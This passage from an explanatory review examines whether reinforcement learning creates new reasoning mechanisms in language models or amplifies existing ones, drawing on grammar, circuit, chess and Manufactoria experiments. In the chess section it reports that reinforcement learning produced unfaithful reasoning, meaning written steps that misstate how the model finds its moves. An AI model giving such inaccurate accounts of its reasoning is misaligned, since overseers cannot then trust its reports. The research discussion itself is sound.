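Yue and colleagues had anticipated the guessing problem and read some of the solutions. They chose GSM8K problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model and the trained model each solved 25 of these, with at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 and 23 of them respectively. They also checked hard AIME problems, after filtering out those that were easy to guess. Of the six they could judge, the base model had correct reasoning for five and the trained model for four. This shows that the smaller base model's rare successes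 often came from correct reasoning, but six problems are too few to settle the disagreement with Wen and colleagues, who studied a larger model with different training. The programming results are stronger evidence, because the curves crossed there too and a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

### How many tokens reinforcement learning changes

Another way to look for new behaviour is to compare the models one token at a time. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, took four pairs of base and trained Qwen models and had each base model answer the problems in MATH-500. At each position, they checked which token the trained model would have put next after the same text.

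The trained model's top-ranked token differed from the base model's at only about 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was usually the base model's second-ranked token, with an average rank between 2.1 and 2.4. The changes were concentrated where the base model was most uncertain. Akgül and colleagues state that the trained model's choice was always among the base model's top five, but their table shows exceptions at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. At 0.12%, a 5,000-token answer would contain about six exceptions.

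They then let the base model write and replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, while random replacements didn't help. The exact match is true almost by definition, because both models always chose their most probable token, so replacing every disagreement produces the trained model's own answer. The small number of replacements needed is more informative. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that replacing a small set of tokens recovers the trained model's accuracy.

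The training recipe affects how unlikely the promoted tokens were under the base model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at positions where the base and trained models diverged strongly. After DAPO training, about 5% of the trained model's top choices at these positions had a base probability below 1%. Under the more conservative SimpleRL recipe, almost none did. Raising DAPO's upper clipping limit increased the share, so results from conservative recipes may understate how much reinforcement learning can change a model.

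Akgül and colleagues also tried to get the same gains without a full reinforcement learning run. They sampled 20 answers to each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solved, then trained a small add-on to favour the uncertain token choices that had led to correct answers and avoid those that had led to wrong ones. This cost about $5 and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 70.6%. Two publicly released reinforcement learning models scored 65.6% and 73.2%. The method weights answers by their advantage within a group, as GRPO does, so it resembles one small round of reinforcement learning. But the add-on learned only from the base model's own samples, which is good evidence that ordinary gains on these benchmarks depend little on new mechanisms.

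Plausible tokens don't necessarily add up to a plausible solution. If training changes 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer, that is 20 tokens. If the base model gave each of them a 20% chance, it would make all 20 choices about once in a hundred trillion attempts. (Its chance of solving the problem could be much higher, because many other wordings would also work.)

A token's rank also doesn't show how the model came to choose it. If training moves 27 from second place to first as the continuation of "3 * (4 + 5) =", it could have strengthened an existing cue or created a new internal link, and Akgül and colleagues would record the same small change in both cases.

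### When a failure is informative

A zero at large *k* says more when researchers know what to expect from the model's performance on easier versions of the problem. If a base model solves five-step versions 33% of the time, the steps are about 80% reliable, and 1,024 failures at fifty steps are no surprise. If it solves the five-step versions 90% of the time, the steps are about 98% reliable and it should solve the fifty-step version in about 36% of attempts. Then 1,024 failures would suggest that long problems need something the short ones don't, perhaps a way of keeping track of a plan. (Researchers would first have to check that the model wasn't just running out of space to write.)

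Reading a base model's failed attempts can help explain why it never solves a problem. If it starts with the right method and makes a mistake at step thirty, it probably has the method but carries it out unreliably. A model that never tries the method may lack it or may just rarely use it. Researchers could distinguish between these two possibilities by writing the first few steps for the model and checking whether it can continue. If it still can't, that is much stronger evidence of a missing mechanism than the absence of correct samples alone.

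Even a method that appears only in the trained model's answers might use existing computations in a new order, or might have been in the pretraining text. Wen and colleagues face a similar problem on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-32B finds correct solutions after few samples without post-training. They can't tell whether the model works out these solutions or has memorized them, because they don't know what its training data contained.

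## Experiments where the pretraining data is known

Researchers can know exactly what is in a small model's pretraining data if they generate all of it with a program. They can then search the data for a method or leave the method out on purpose. If a method that was absent from the data appears after reinforcement learning, the model can't have copied it from its pretraining text. Researchers can also pretrain several models on slightly different data, give them all the same post-training and see which differences matter. With a commercial base model, each such comparison would mean repeating an extremely expensive training run.

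A base model may contain mechanisms that its pretraining data didn't require. For example, a network trained only on single additions and single multiplications might develop a link between the two as a by-product. Controlled data can therefore show that the model never saw a method during pretraining, but showing that the base model lacked the mechanism takes further tests.

### A grammar with twenty letters

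The most direct experiment of this kind, by Abdulsalam and colleagues, appeared in July 2026. An earlier version of the paper was titled *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, and the revised version adds a test on an ordinary language model.

The main experiment uses an artificial language of twenty letters, with rules for expanding each letter into a string of two to six letters. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. The rules also work backwards, so *nd* can contract to *q*.

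The pretraining data consists of random walks through this language. A program starts from a random word and takes 5 to 50 steps, each time applying one legal expansion or contraction and writing down the result. It never applies more than one rule per line, and the walks have no goal. The researchers trained a small 12-layer model to predict this text.

For post-training, they took a target letter, expanded it several times, and gave the model only the final word and the target. The model had to work back to the target, writing out each step. For example, applying one rule at a time turns *ndiq* into *qiq*, then *qs*, then *a*. An answer earned a reward if it had the right format and ended at the target.

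Because the researchers knew every rule, they could sort the contractions in the model's answers into four classes:

| Class | Example | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | *ndiq* → *qiq* | Applied one rule |
| Macro | *qiq* → *a* | Contracted *iq* to *s* and then *qs* to *a*, in one step |
| Parallel | *ndiq* → *qs* | Contracted *nd* and *iq* separately, in one step |
| Spurious | *ndiq* → *siq* | Made a change that no combination of rules allows |

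Lack of space makes problems hard in this experiment. The model could write at most 256 tokens, and the researchers grouped problems by how far a solution made of primitive steps would exceed that limit. In the easiest group, such a solution fits. In the others, the model has to save space, for instance by going straight from *qiq* to *a*.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of the test problems and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts.

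The zero result depends on the space limit. With more room, the pretrained model might have reduced the same words one rule at a time. The result shows that it almost never compressed its steps enough to fit. Of the five degrees of change, this one is compression, at least in the written steps.

### How the compressed steps appeared

Compression appeared late in training. The model first got better at primitive contractions. Legal macro and parallel contractions then became more common, overtaking the primitive ones near iteration 12,500. The model then settled on a set of compressed steps that it reused. Anyone who stopped the run at iteration 10,000 could reasonably have concluded that reinforcement learning only made old steps more reliable.

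The first compressed steps must have been accidents, because training can reinforce only what the model samples. The model sampled each token from its five most probable, so even its earliest shortcuts used tokens it already ranked fairly high. A model that has learned the rules imperfectly will sometimes skip a step, and some of those skips will be valid shortcuts.

The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so it didn't directly distinguish legal shortcuts from illegal ones. The prompt contained the target, so in principle the model could have learned to write it immediately. That jump would be loosely legal, because the word was produced by expanding the target. A shortcut's legality alone therefore doesn't show that the model worked out the steps it skipped. Better evidence is that the model built up a repertoire of compressed steps and kept reusing them.

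Abdulsalam and colleagues then compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which imitates only the successful answers. Both methods used the same problems, four sampled answers per problem and the same penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. Rejection fine-tuning improved quickly, then levelled off. It produced many contractions outside the original rules, but most were spurious. Reinforcement learning produced fewer spurious contractions and increasingly concentrated on legal ones, so its advantage didn't come from trying more new contractions.

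The researchers trace the difference to the failed answers. Suppose a group of *G* answers contains *n* successes, and a particular contraction appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, GRPO's overall push on that contraction is proportional to

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

If two of four answers succeed, and a spurious contraction appears in one success and both failures, the bracket equals ½ − 1 = −½. GRPO therefore discourages the contraction, while rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy it from the successful answer. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would update the model in the same direction. Abdulsalam and colleagues use this to explain the early success of rejection fine-tuning.

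In this comparison, copying successful solutions stopped helping well before reinforcement learning did. This counts against the simplest version of selection, in which the base model already produces complete solutions and training only has to copy them.

### What pretraining had to supply

Reinforcement learning did not lead to compression in every pretrained model. The researchers multiplied the weight of every available contraction by a number ρ when generating the pretraining data, and set ρ to 4 in the main experiment. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all otherwise equally likely, the contraction comes next 25% of the time when ρ is 1 and about 57% of the time when ρ is 4.

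With higher values of ρ, the model developed compressed steps earlier in reinforcement learning and used them more often. At low values, it never reliably developed them. But raising ρ makes contractions both more common and more likely to follow one another.

To separate these effects, the researchers pretrained a control model on data with about as many contractions as the ρ = 2 data, but fewer in a row. During reinforcement learning, this model behaved much like the one pretrained at ρ = 1.

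This is good evidence that chained practice in pretraining matters, but it doesn't show why. Perhaps the model learned a procedure from the chains that reinforcement learning could then shorten. Or a model with less practice at chains may solve fewer problems at first and so get fewer rewards to learn from. Comparing models with equal initial success rates would help distinguish these explanations.

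### Boolean circuits in Qwen3-4B

Each macro in the grammar is always the same string, so the model could simply have memorised a list of rewarded rewrites. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B, an open model, using problems where the strings keep changing.

Each problem is a Boolean circuit, a list of gates that combine true and false values. An XOR gate, written ⊕, outputs true when its two inputs differ, so B ⊕ B is always false and the two-gate circuit A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) simplifies to A. A primitive solution eliminates one gate per line, while a macro goes directly to A.

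The researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens. They used SFT to teach the model what each token did and how to eliminate a single gate, without showing it any of the macros they later studied. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, limiting each answer to 128 tokens and rewarding only the final result.

After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27 of the 40 problems that required saving one line. It also solved 20 of 40 when it had to save two lines, 6 of 40 for three lines, and 4 of 40 for four. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and a program checked each step with exact Boolean algebra.

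The researchers also counted how often the trained model correctly used particular simplifications where they applied. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". X and Y can be any part of a circuit.

| Simplification | Shown in SFT | Required in RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | No | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | No | 7 of 9 |
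| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model can't have memorised particular strings. It also correctly used X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X in seven of nine circuits, though neither stage of training had required it. That rule resembles the two that training did require, because in all three, part of the circuit is constant and drops out. The final rule in the table works differently, and the model never applied it. The model therefore learned something more general than a list of strings but much narrower than Boolean algebra.

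The circuit test lacks the control over pretraining data that makes the grammar experiment convincing. Qwen3-4B's pretraining text almost certainly includes Boolean algebra. Once SFT had taught the model what each gate does, it may have been able to draw on that knowledge, and reinforcement learning may only have taught it to write less. The rule it used in zero out of eleven cases is a standard law called absorption. A model recalling textbook algebra might have used it at least once, so the result is weak evidence against this explanation, although nothing in the training had given the model a reason to use the rule.

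### Two readings of the grammar study

Both sides can cite the grammar result. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplied weak ingredients and reinforcement learning built procedures from them. No line of the pretraining data applied two rules at once, but the model did so routinely after reinforcement learning. A defender of the reuse view can reply that pretraining taught the model every rule and how to write a contraction, and that compression failed to develop without enough chained practice.

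The study examined only the written steps, which can't show whether training built a new mechanism in the stricter sense. When the trained model goes from *qiq* to *a*, one layer might contract *iq* to *s* and pass the result to a later layer, which contracts *qs* to *a*. If the base model had no such link between layers, training built a new mechanism in that sense. Alternatively, the model might have stored "*qiq* becomes *a*" as one more rule and looked it up in the same way as the original rules, which would be closer to learning a new fact.

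To help tell these possibilities apart, researchers could ablate whatever the model uses to contract *iq* to *s* and check whether the model can still go from *qiq* to *a*. If it can't, the macro probably still uses the old rule. If it can, the macro no longer depends on that rule, though researchers would still need to find out how the macro works.

Existing interpretability research on models with controlled pretraining studies supervised training. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* reports that fine-tuning changed pretrained capabilities only minimally, and describes "reverse" fine-tuning as a way to revive a capability. This fits the reuse view well. But the researchers deliberately used a small learning rate, so each update changed the weights only slightly, and such a supervised run doesn't tell us what thousands of rounds of reinforcement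 learning would do.

### Longer problems and unfamiliar settings

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, asked when reinforcement learning adds anything. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems. A program decided which quantities depended on which, then wrote them into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo. The number of operations determined the difficulty.

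Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems from one of four difficulty ranges, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right, so lucky guesses couldn't inflate pass@k.

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or too hard for the model.

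Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the pass@k dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which ordinary pretraining covers heavily, and found that base models caught up. Researchers who found real gains often used synthetic puzzles that were rare in the base models' pretraining data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish which of the five degrees the gains belong to.

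Greater reliability could account for many of them, because errors compound over many steps. If a base model gets each operation right 68% of the time, its pass@128 would be about 93% on ten-operation problems but only about 6% on twenty-operation ones. The model could therefore solve almost every problem within its pretraining range and almost none beyond it, even if it already had all the methods it needed. Measuring its single-attempt accuracy on shorter problems would help test this explanation.

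In another comparison by Zhang and colleagues, all the base models learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in one setting. For a second setting, the pretraining data contained only two-operation problems, and the researchers varied the number of these problems. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings equally, with problems of every length.

When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, models failed to transfer their skills to it. At 1%, the skills transferred even to twenty-operation problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% of the pretraining data is 100 million tokens, although Zhang and colleagues call such exposure sparse.

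They conclude that reinforcement learning needs the basic skills to be present already. The experiment supports this as a practical rule. It is weaker evidence about what a network can build, because a model that rarely answers correctly in a setting also receives few rewards there. Reinforcement learning needed a starting point, but that starting point may not have contained the mechanism the model eventually used.

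Finally, they studied mid-training, an extra stage of next-token training on narrower data between pretraining and post-training. They divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Models did best on problems of that length when all or most of the compute went to mid-training. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, models did better when 80% of the compute went to reinforcement learning. Combining the two stages also beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these harder problems.

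Mid-training complicates any comparison that starts from a publicly released model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may explain why Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning so much better than Llama models. If a developer mid-trains a model on worked solutions before releasing it as a "base" model, researchers may attribute a skill to general pretraining when the model learned it in mid-training.

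### Combining known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled the individual skills instead of the whole pretraining dataset. The skills were functions that transform strings, and the model learned each one separately before reinforcement learning began. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* removes its first letter, applying *f* and then *g* to "cat" gives "ac".

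Reinforcement learning enabled the model to apply combinations of functions it had not seen. The model could also handle chains of more than two functions, although training had included none that long. Practice at combining functions in one task also helped in a different task if the model knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

This looks like chaining if the model writes down the result of *f* before applying *g*, and like compression if it gives the final string at once. Yuan and colleagues describe it as a new skill. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the experiment began with a large pretrained model, so reinforcement learning may only have amplified an existing way of combining operations. The transfer between tasks makes their objection more plausible, since it suggests a general routine for using one result as the next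 input, and ordinary text contains many examples of that. But if the model already had the routine, it is odd that next-token training on the same data didn't bring it out.

Other researchers found it harder to get models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning, often reaching more than 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on separate skills may not be enough for models to combine them, whereas training on combined tasks improves the separate skills too.

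These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues, who rewarded the model for combining functions. The *OMEGA* training data by design contained no problems that required both skills, so training never rewarded the combination. A model may need some reward for combining two skills before it learns to combine them, even when it performs each one well.

The results in *Select and Improve* are harder to reconcile, because reinforcement learning on combined problems helped only if SFT had already included some. This is possibly because the reinforcement learning problems had three to five parts. A model that had never combined anything might fail nearly all of them and earn almost no reward, while Yuan and colleagues' model could start with pairs. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that training works best on problems the model can occasionally solve. Repeating the *Select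 and Improve* experiment, but starting with two-part problems, would test this explanation directly.

*OMEGA* also includes problems that require a new strategy, and developing one would be closer to the largest of the five degrees of change. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on problems like those in training, but accuracy on the new-strategy problems stayed near zero in most settings. This supports the reuse view only modestly, because training is unlikely to produce a strategy that the training problems don't require.

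### Ciphers and chess

An approach that takes less compute is to use an ordinary base model and choose a task that is rare in its pretraining data. If post-training mainly elicits existing skills, the model should struggle to learn it. Marks and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of this kind, one on each side of the question. Guo and colleagues' models struggled with unfamiliar ciphers, while Donoway and colleagues' models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

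The two results are compatible, because a model that struggles to learn a cipher may still learn it eventually, and one model can build a new skill for chess while another fails to build one for encryption. If the chess result holds up, it could be an example of the largest change, a new component with no counterpart in the base model. But it would only show what fine-tuning can do, and reinforcement learning on a model's own answers might not produce the same change.

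It is also unclear what "from scratch" means for chess. Marks and colleagues themselves use chess to illustrate what pretraining can teach, because predicting how varied games continue requires understanding the rules. A small model might therefore start with some weak knowledge of the board, even if it can't solve any difficult puzzles.

In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned small pretrained models, with 28 million and 125 million parameters, on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples. The models learned to propose legal chess moves and solve chess problems accurately. The number of examples a model needs is some evidence of what it already knew, and the information measure proposed by Donoway and colleagues makes that evidence more precise.

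Their analysis suggests why learning chess from nothing should start slowly. Suppose a set of puzzles relies on *n* separate ideas, and each example illustrates one of them at random. To see every idea at least once, a model needs on average

$$n\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

examples. For twenty ideas, such as forks and pins, that comes to about 72. Until then, the model will keep meeting puzzles that depend on an idea it has never seen. A model that already knew all twenty might need only an example or two to show it what the task was.

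The same analysis implies that a model could learn something entirely new about a rare subject, such as an unusual cipher, and hardly improve on a broad test. If a new rule applies to 1% of test questions and improves predictions by one bit on each, the average improves by only 0.01 bits. Researchers therefore need to test the rare skill separately.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains*, found that fine-tuning a model to predict the best chess move directly made later reinforcement learning effective and gave the strongest performance. However, the reinforcement learning also led to unfaithful reasoning, so the model's written steps are a poor guide to how it finds its moves. Checking every line, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did in their grammar, would reveal much less here.

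A more conclusive chess experiment would use two small models, one pretrained on text that includes chess and the other on the same text with all the chess removed. Both would then learn the rules from a short set of examples and practise puzzles through reinforcement learning. If the second model developed an internal representation of a pinned piece, for example, and ablating that representation made the model fail puzzles that involve pins, researchers would have strong evidence that post-training had built it. They could use the first model to test whether post-training builds a new representation when a usable one already exists.

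## Abilities that appear only after long reinforcement learning

In the grammar experiment, compressed rewrites became common only late in training, so a shorter run would have missed them. Much of the evidence for the reuse view comes from short runs, such as the 500 to 1,000 training steps in *Select and Improve*. AI developers can train for much longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour.) It also cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. If new mechanisms take that much training to build, short experiments would miss them and make the reuse view look stronger than it is.

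### ProRL and its plateau

Nvidia's ProRL, from May 2025, was an early attempt at longer reinforcement learning, starting from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to Khatri and colleagues, the run took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and the model learned solution strategies beyond its original abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains were in two-dimensional letter puzzles from Reasoning Gym, where the starting model performed poorly.

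Poor performance doesn't mean that the starting model lacked the ability. With enough attempts, it solved all the dice problems Wu and colleagues gave it. The starting model was also distilled, so even if it had failed every attempt, that would be little evidence about the base model it was built from.

Coverage can also grow after a short run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics for only 200 steps, and its pass@1,024 on BoxNet, another Reasoning Gym task, rose from 34% to 51%. They show that training can widen coverage just by making rare strategies more frequent.

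Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the two models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per model to each question. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers about 44% of the time. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared items pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. The base model used binary search on another question in the same benchmark, so training probably taught it where to apply a method it could already use.

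Longer training doesn't always bring further gains. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had already been trained for 3,000 steps. When they used 16 answers per problem, its mathematics scores stopped improving and then fell, but with 512 the scores began to rise again.

The larger groups help because they are more likely to include rare successes. A solution that appears once in 1,000 answers turns up in about 1.6% of groups of 16, but in about 40% of groups of 512. Liu and colleagues conclude that some apparent limits of RLVR come from the training algorithm, and their result supports this. It gives less support to the construction view, because the extra samples help by finding solutions the model already produces occasionally. Their simulation consists of 128,000 token probabilities, with no network in which a mechanism could form, and every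 correct token still became more probable when the groups were large enough.

### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues ran the most systematic study of longer training, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They found that a model's average success rate on held-out problems, $R_C$, follows an S-shaped curve as compute *C* increases:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

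Here $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. A short run can miss most of the gain. If *B* is 2, a run that stops at a quarter of $C_{\text{mid}}$ gets about 6% of the total gain, while one that continues to four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gets about 94%.

The curve also held up under heavy training. In the largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 100,000 stayed close to the actual results. This is mild evidence against a late burst of new abilities, at least in mathematics. The evidence is limited because the curve shows an average across 1,000 problems, which would still rise smoothly if each problem went abruptly from unsolved to solved at a different time.

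The ceiling *A* depends on the settings, so it can't measure the limit of what the base model contains. Doing one part of the computation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and allowing longer answers raised it too.

The shape of the curve doesn't favour either view. Cheng and colleagues derive a similar curve from a mathematical model in which training only changes how often the network uses each strategy in a fixed set. Other processes could presumably produce it too.

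### Near-zero reward followed by a jump

Sun and colleagues report a much more sudden change. Their main test is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language and generated new puzzles for it. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, a program has to accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 742 of these puzzles and tested it on 100 others.

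Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test case, because a group of attempts with no success gives no learning signal. So the researchers began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fully correct programs were still extremely rare.

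They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The success rate on the training puzzles then rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the final model solved the whole test set.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term from supervised learning for when a network fits its training examples early and generalises to new ones much later. Their model at first failed on its training puzzles too, so the resemblance is mainly in the shape of the learning curve.

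The model still had some correct answers to learn from during those 450 steps. Each step used 768 answers, for a total of about 346,000. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, about 35 of them would have been fully correct.

The result is one of the clearest behavioural challenges to the reuse view, but the initial score of zero does not prove that the ability was absent before the training. If the researchers drew exactly 128 samples for each of the 100 test puzzles, all 12,800 could have failed even with an average success rate of about 0.02%, although the failure of plain GRPO suggests that the true rate was lower. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had also already gone through post-training, which often makes a model's answers less varied, so its base model might have solved some of the puzzles.

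It is also unclear whether the method was new. The programming language was new, but recognising a pattern by tracking how much of it has appeared is a standard exercise in computer science. Sun and colleagues note the game's similarity to such exercises, though they argue that its limited set of parts calls for unusual strategies. Training may have created a new way of solving puzzles or taught the model to express a familiar method in the new language.

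The same jump occurred with Nemotron-14B on the same puzzles, and with the Qwen model on a related puzzle family and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single features of the simulations, such as a moving box or gravity, the model solved 60% to 70% of some problems that combined two features, up from almost none. It still failed on simulations arranged so that the motion repeats perfectly, which needed a different kind of solution. On a harder Manufactoria family, training with partial credit never produced a fully correct program.

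### What could cause a late jump

Selection alone can produce a long plateau and then a sudden rise. Suppose a model can make the decisive choice that leads to a correct program from the beginning, but does so only once in 100,000 answers, and every success makes that choice 30% more likely across all the puzzles. With 768 answers per step, early successes are so rare that the rate takes about 560 steps to reach 0.13%. By then there is about one success per step, and the number grows with each step, so the rate gets close to 100% in about six more. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes theoretical work with a similar two-stage pattern, in which training first strengthens good choices the model has already sampled, and the model samples the best ones only later.

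Small gains in reliability can have the same effect, as in the earlier calculation with fifty steps. Suppose a correct program needs twenty correct choices, each independent of the others:

| Accuracy of each choice | Fully correct programs |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An improvement from 70% to 80% would barely show on a graph of success rates, while one from 80% to 99% would look like a jump.

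Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same relationship as the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s*, if it gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. With 99.9%, it can complete about 693.

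Real models depart from this formula. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth word even Qwen3-32B had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy fell further when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, so mistakes led to more mistakes. This could make a late jump steeper than in the table, because a model that makes fewer early mistakes also does better on later steps.

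With their method, researchers could also give each saved checkpoint the correct beginning of a Manufactoria program and check only the next line. If accuracy on that line improves steadily throughout the plateau, gradual gains in reliability can explain the jump. If the model already got most lines right and suddenly learns one kind, such as what to do when a colour doesn't fit the pattern, the change is more specific. It might be a new mechanism, or training might have made a rare choice more likely.

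Another possibility is that the model learned the parts of the ability in earlier training. Sun and colleagues found that practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were of the right kind. Practice at matching other colour patterns led to almost complete mastery of the target family, while practice at reading the colours as binary numbers, which was about equally difficult, did not. Setlur and Kumar likewise report that rewarding progress during a solution enabled a model to solve many problems that its starting model had missed in 256 samples, whereas rewarding only the final answer rarely had this effect.

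Even if this explanation is right, post-training may have created a pattern-matching mechanism before the jump, through practice on related puzzles. The reuse view is correct only if that practice strengthened something the model had already learned in pretraining.

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a sudden jump in ability doesn't require a new operation. They analysed a one-layer transformer that tracks a state through a series of changes, writing down each result. They fixed the part that applies a single change so that it worked perfectly from the start. Training could alter only the part that decides which change to apply next. When the training problems increased gradually in length, progress was smooth. When there were large gaps between the lengths, progress stalled for long periods and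 then came suddenly. Training did more than make a pretrained skill reliable, because the transformer still had to learn to find the next change. In the terms used earlier, it learned to chain an operation it already had.

A jump could also coincide with a change of settings, such as a higher learning rate or new data in the training mix. ProRL periodically resets the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift, which could allow a sudden change. These are unlikely explanations for the result from Sun and colleagues, who kept the learning rate constant, used no drift penalty, and saw the jump hundreds of steps after the switch in reward. To check other runs, researchers could return to a checkpoint from before the jump and continue with the old settings and data.

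Leaked data is harder to rule out. If a benchmark's problems appeared in pretraining, reinforcement learning might only bring out memorised answers. If they appeared in the reinforcement learning data, the model could memorise what earned a reward over many repetitions. Manufactoria's puzzles were generated, so they are unlikely to have appeared in pretraining. The test puzzles were separate from the training puzzles, so memorisation during reinforcement learning is also unlikely, although both sets came from the same generator.

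### Looking inside during the plateau

Supervised grokking shows what internal measurements could add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a study of small networks that had learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers worked out the finished network's method, which uses trigonometric identities, and then measured how much of that mechanism was present at each earlier checkpoint. The mechanism had grown gradually throughout the plateau, when accuracy on new sums barely changed.

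The same approach would distinguish between the two views in a run like the one on Manufactoria. If training constructs the mechanism, it should be missing from the base model and grow during the plateau. If training reuses an existing mechanism, it should be there from the start, and training should change only how strongly or when it operates. Researchers would first have to understand the finished mechanism, which is far harder in a language model than in a network that only does addition.

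A sudden change in behaviour doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites evidence that the dominant component of the weight changes accounts for nearly all the gain in reasoning and develops roughly linearly during training.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) comes closest to tracking how a model changes internally during reinforcement learning. The study trained small instruction-tuned models to play tic-tac-toe with GRPO and applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at every checkpoint. The models played much better after training, but they improved by making better use of features of the prompt and did not develop higher-level strategic reasoning. This supports the view that post-training reuses existing mechanisms, at least for this task. Tic-tac-toe may not require much strategy, though, so the finding may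 not extend to harder problems.

### What frontier models can show

The most advanced models of 2026 solve problems that were open, or out of reach for any model, a year earlier. These results seem to match what the construction view would predict from much heavier reinforcement learning, but they don't establish that training created new mechanisms. A base model may already contain every technique needed to solve a problem that people haven't solved, since a new proof may combine known methods in an order nobody had tried. The grandmaster experiments with AlphaZero had a similar limitation, because they tested whether a concept was new to people.

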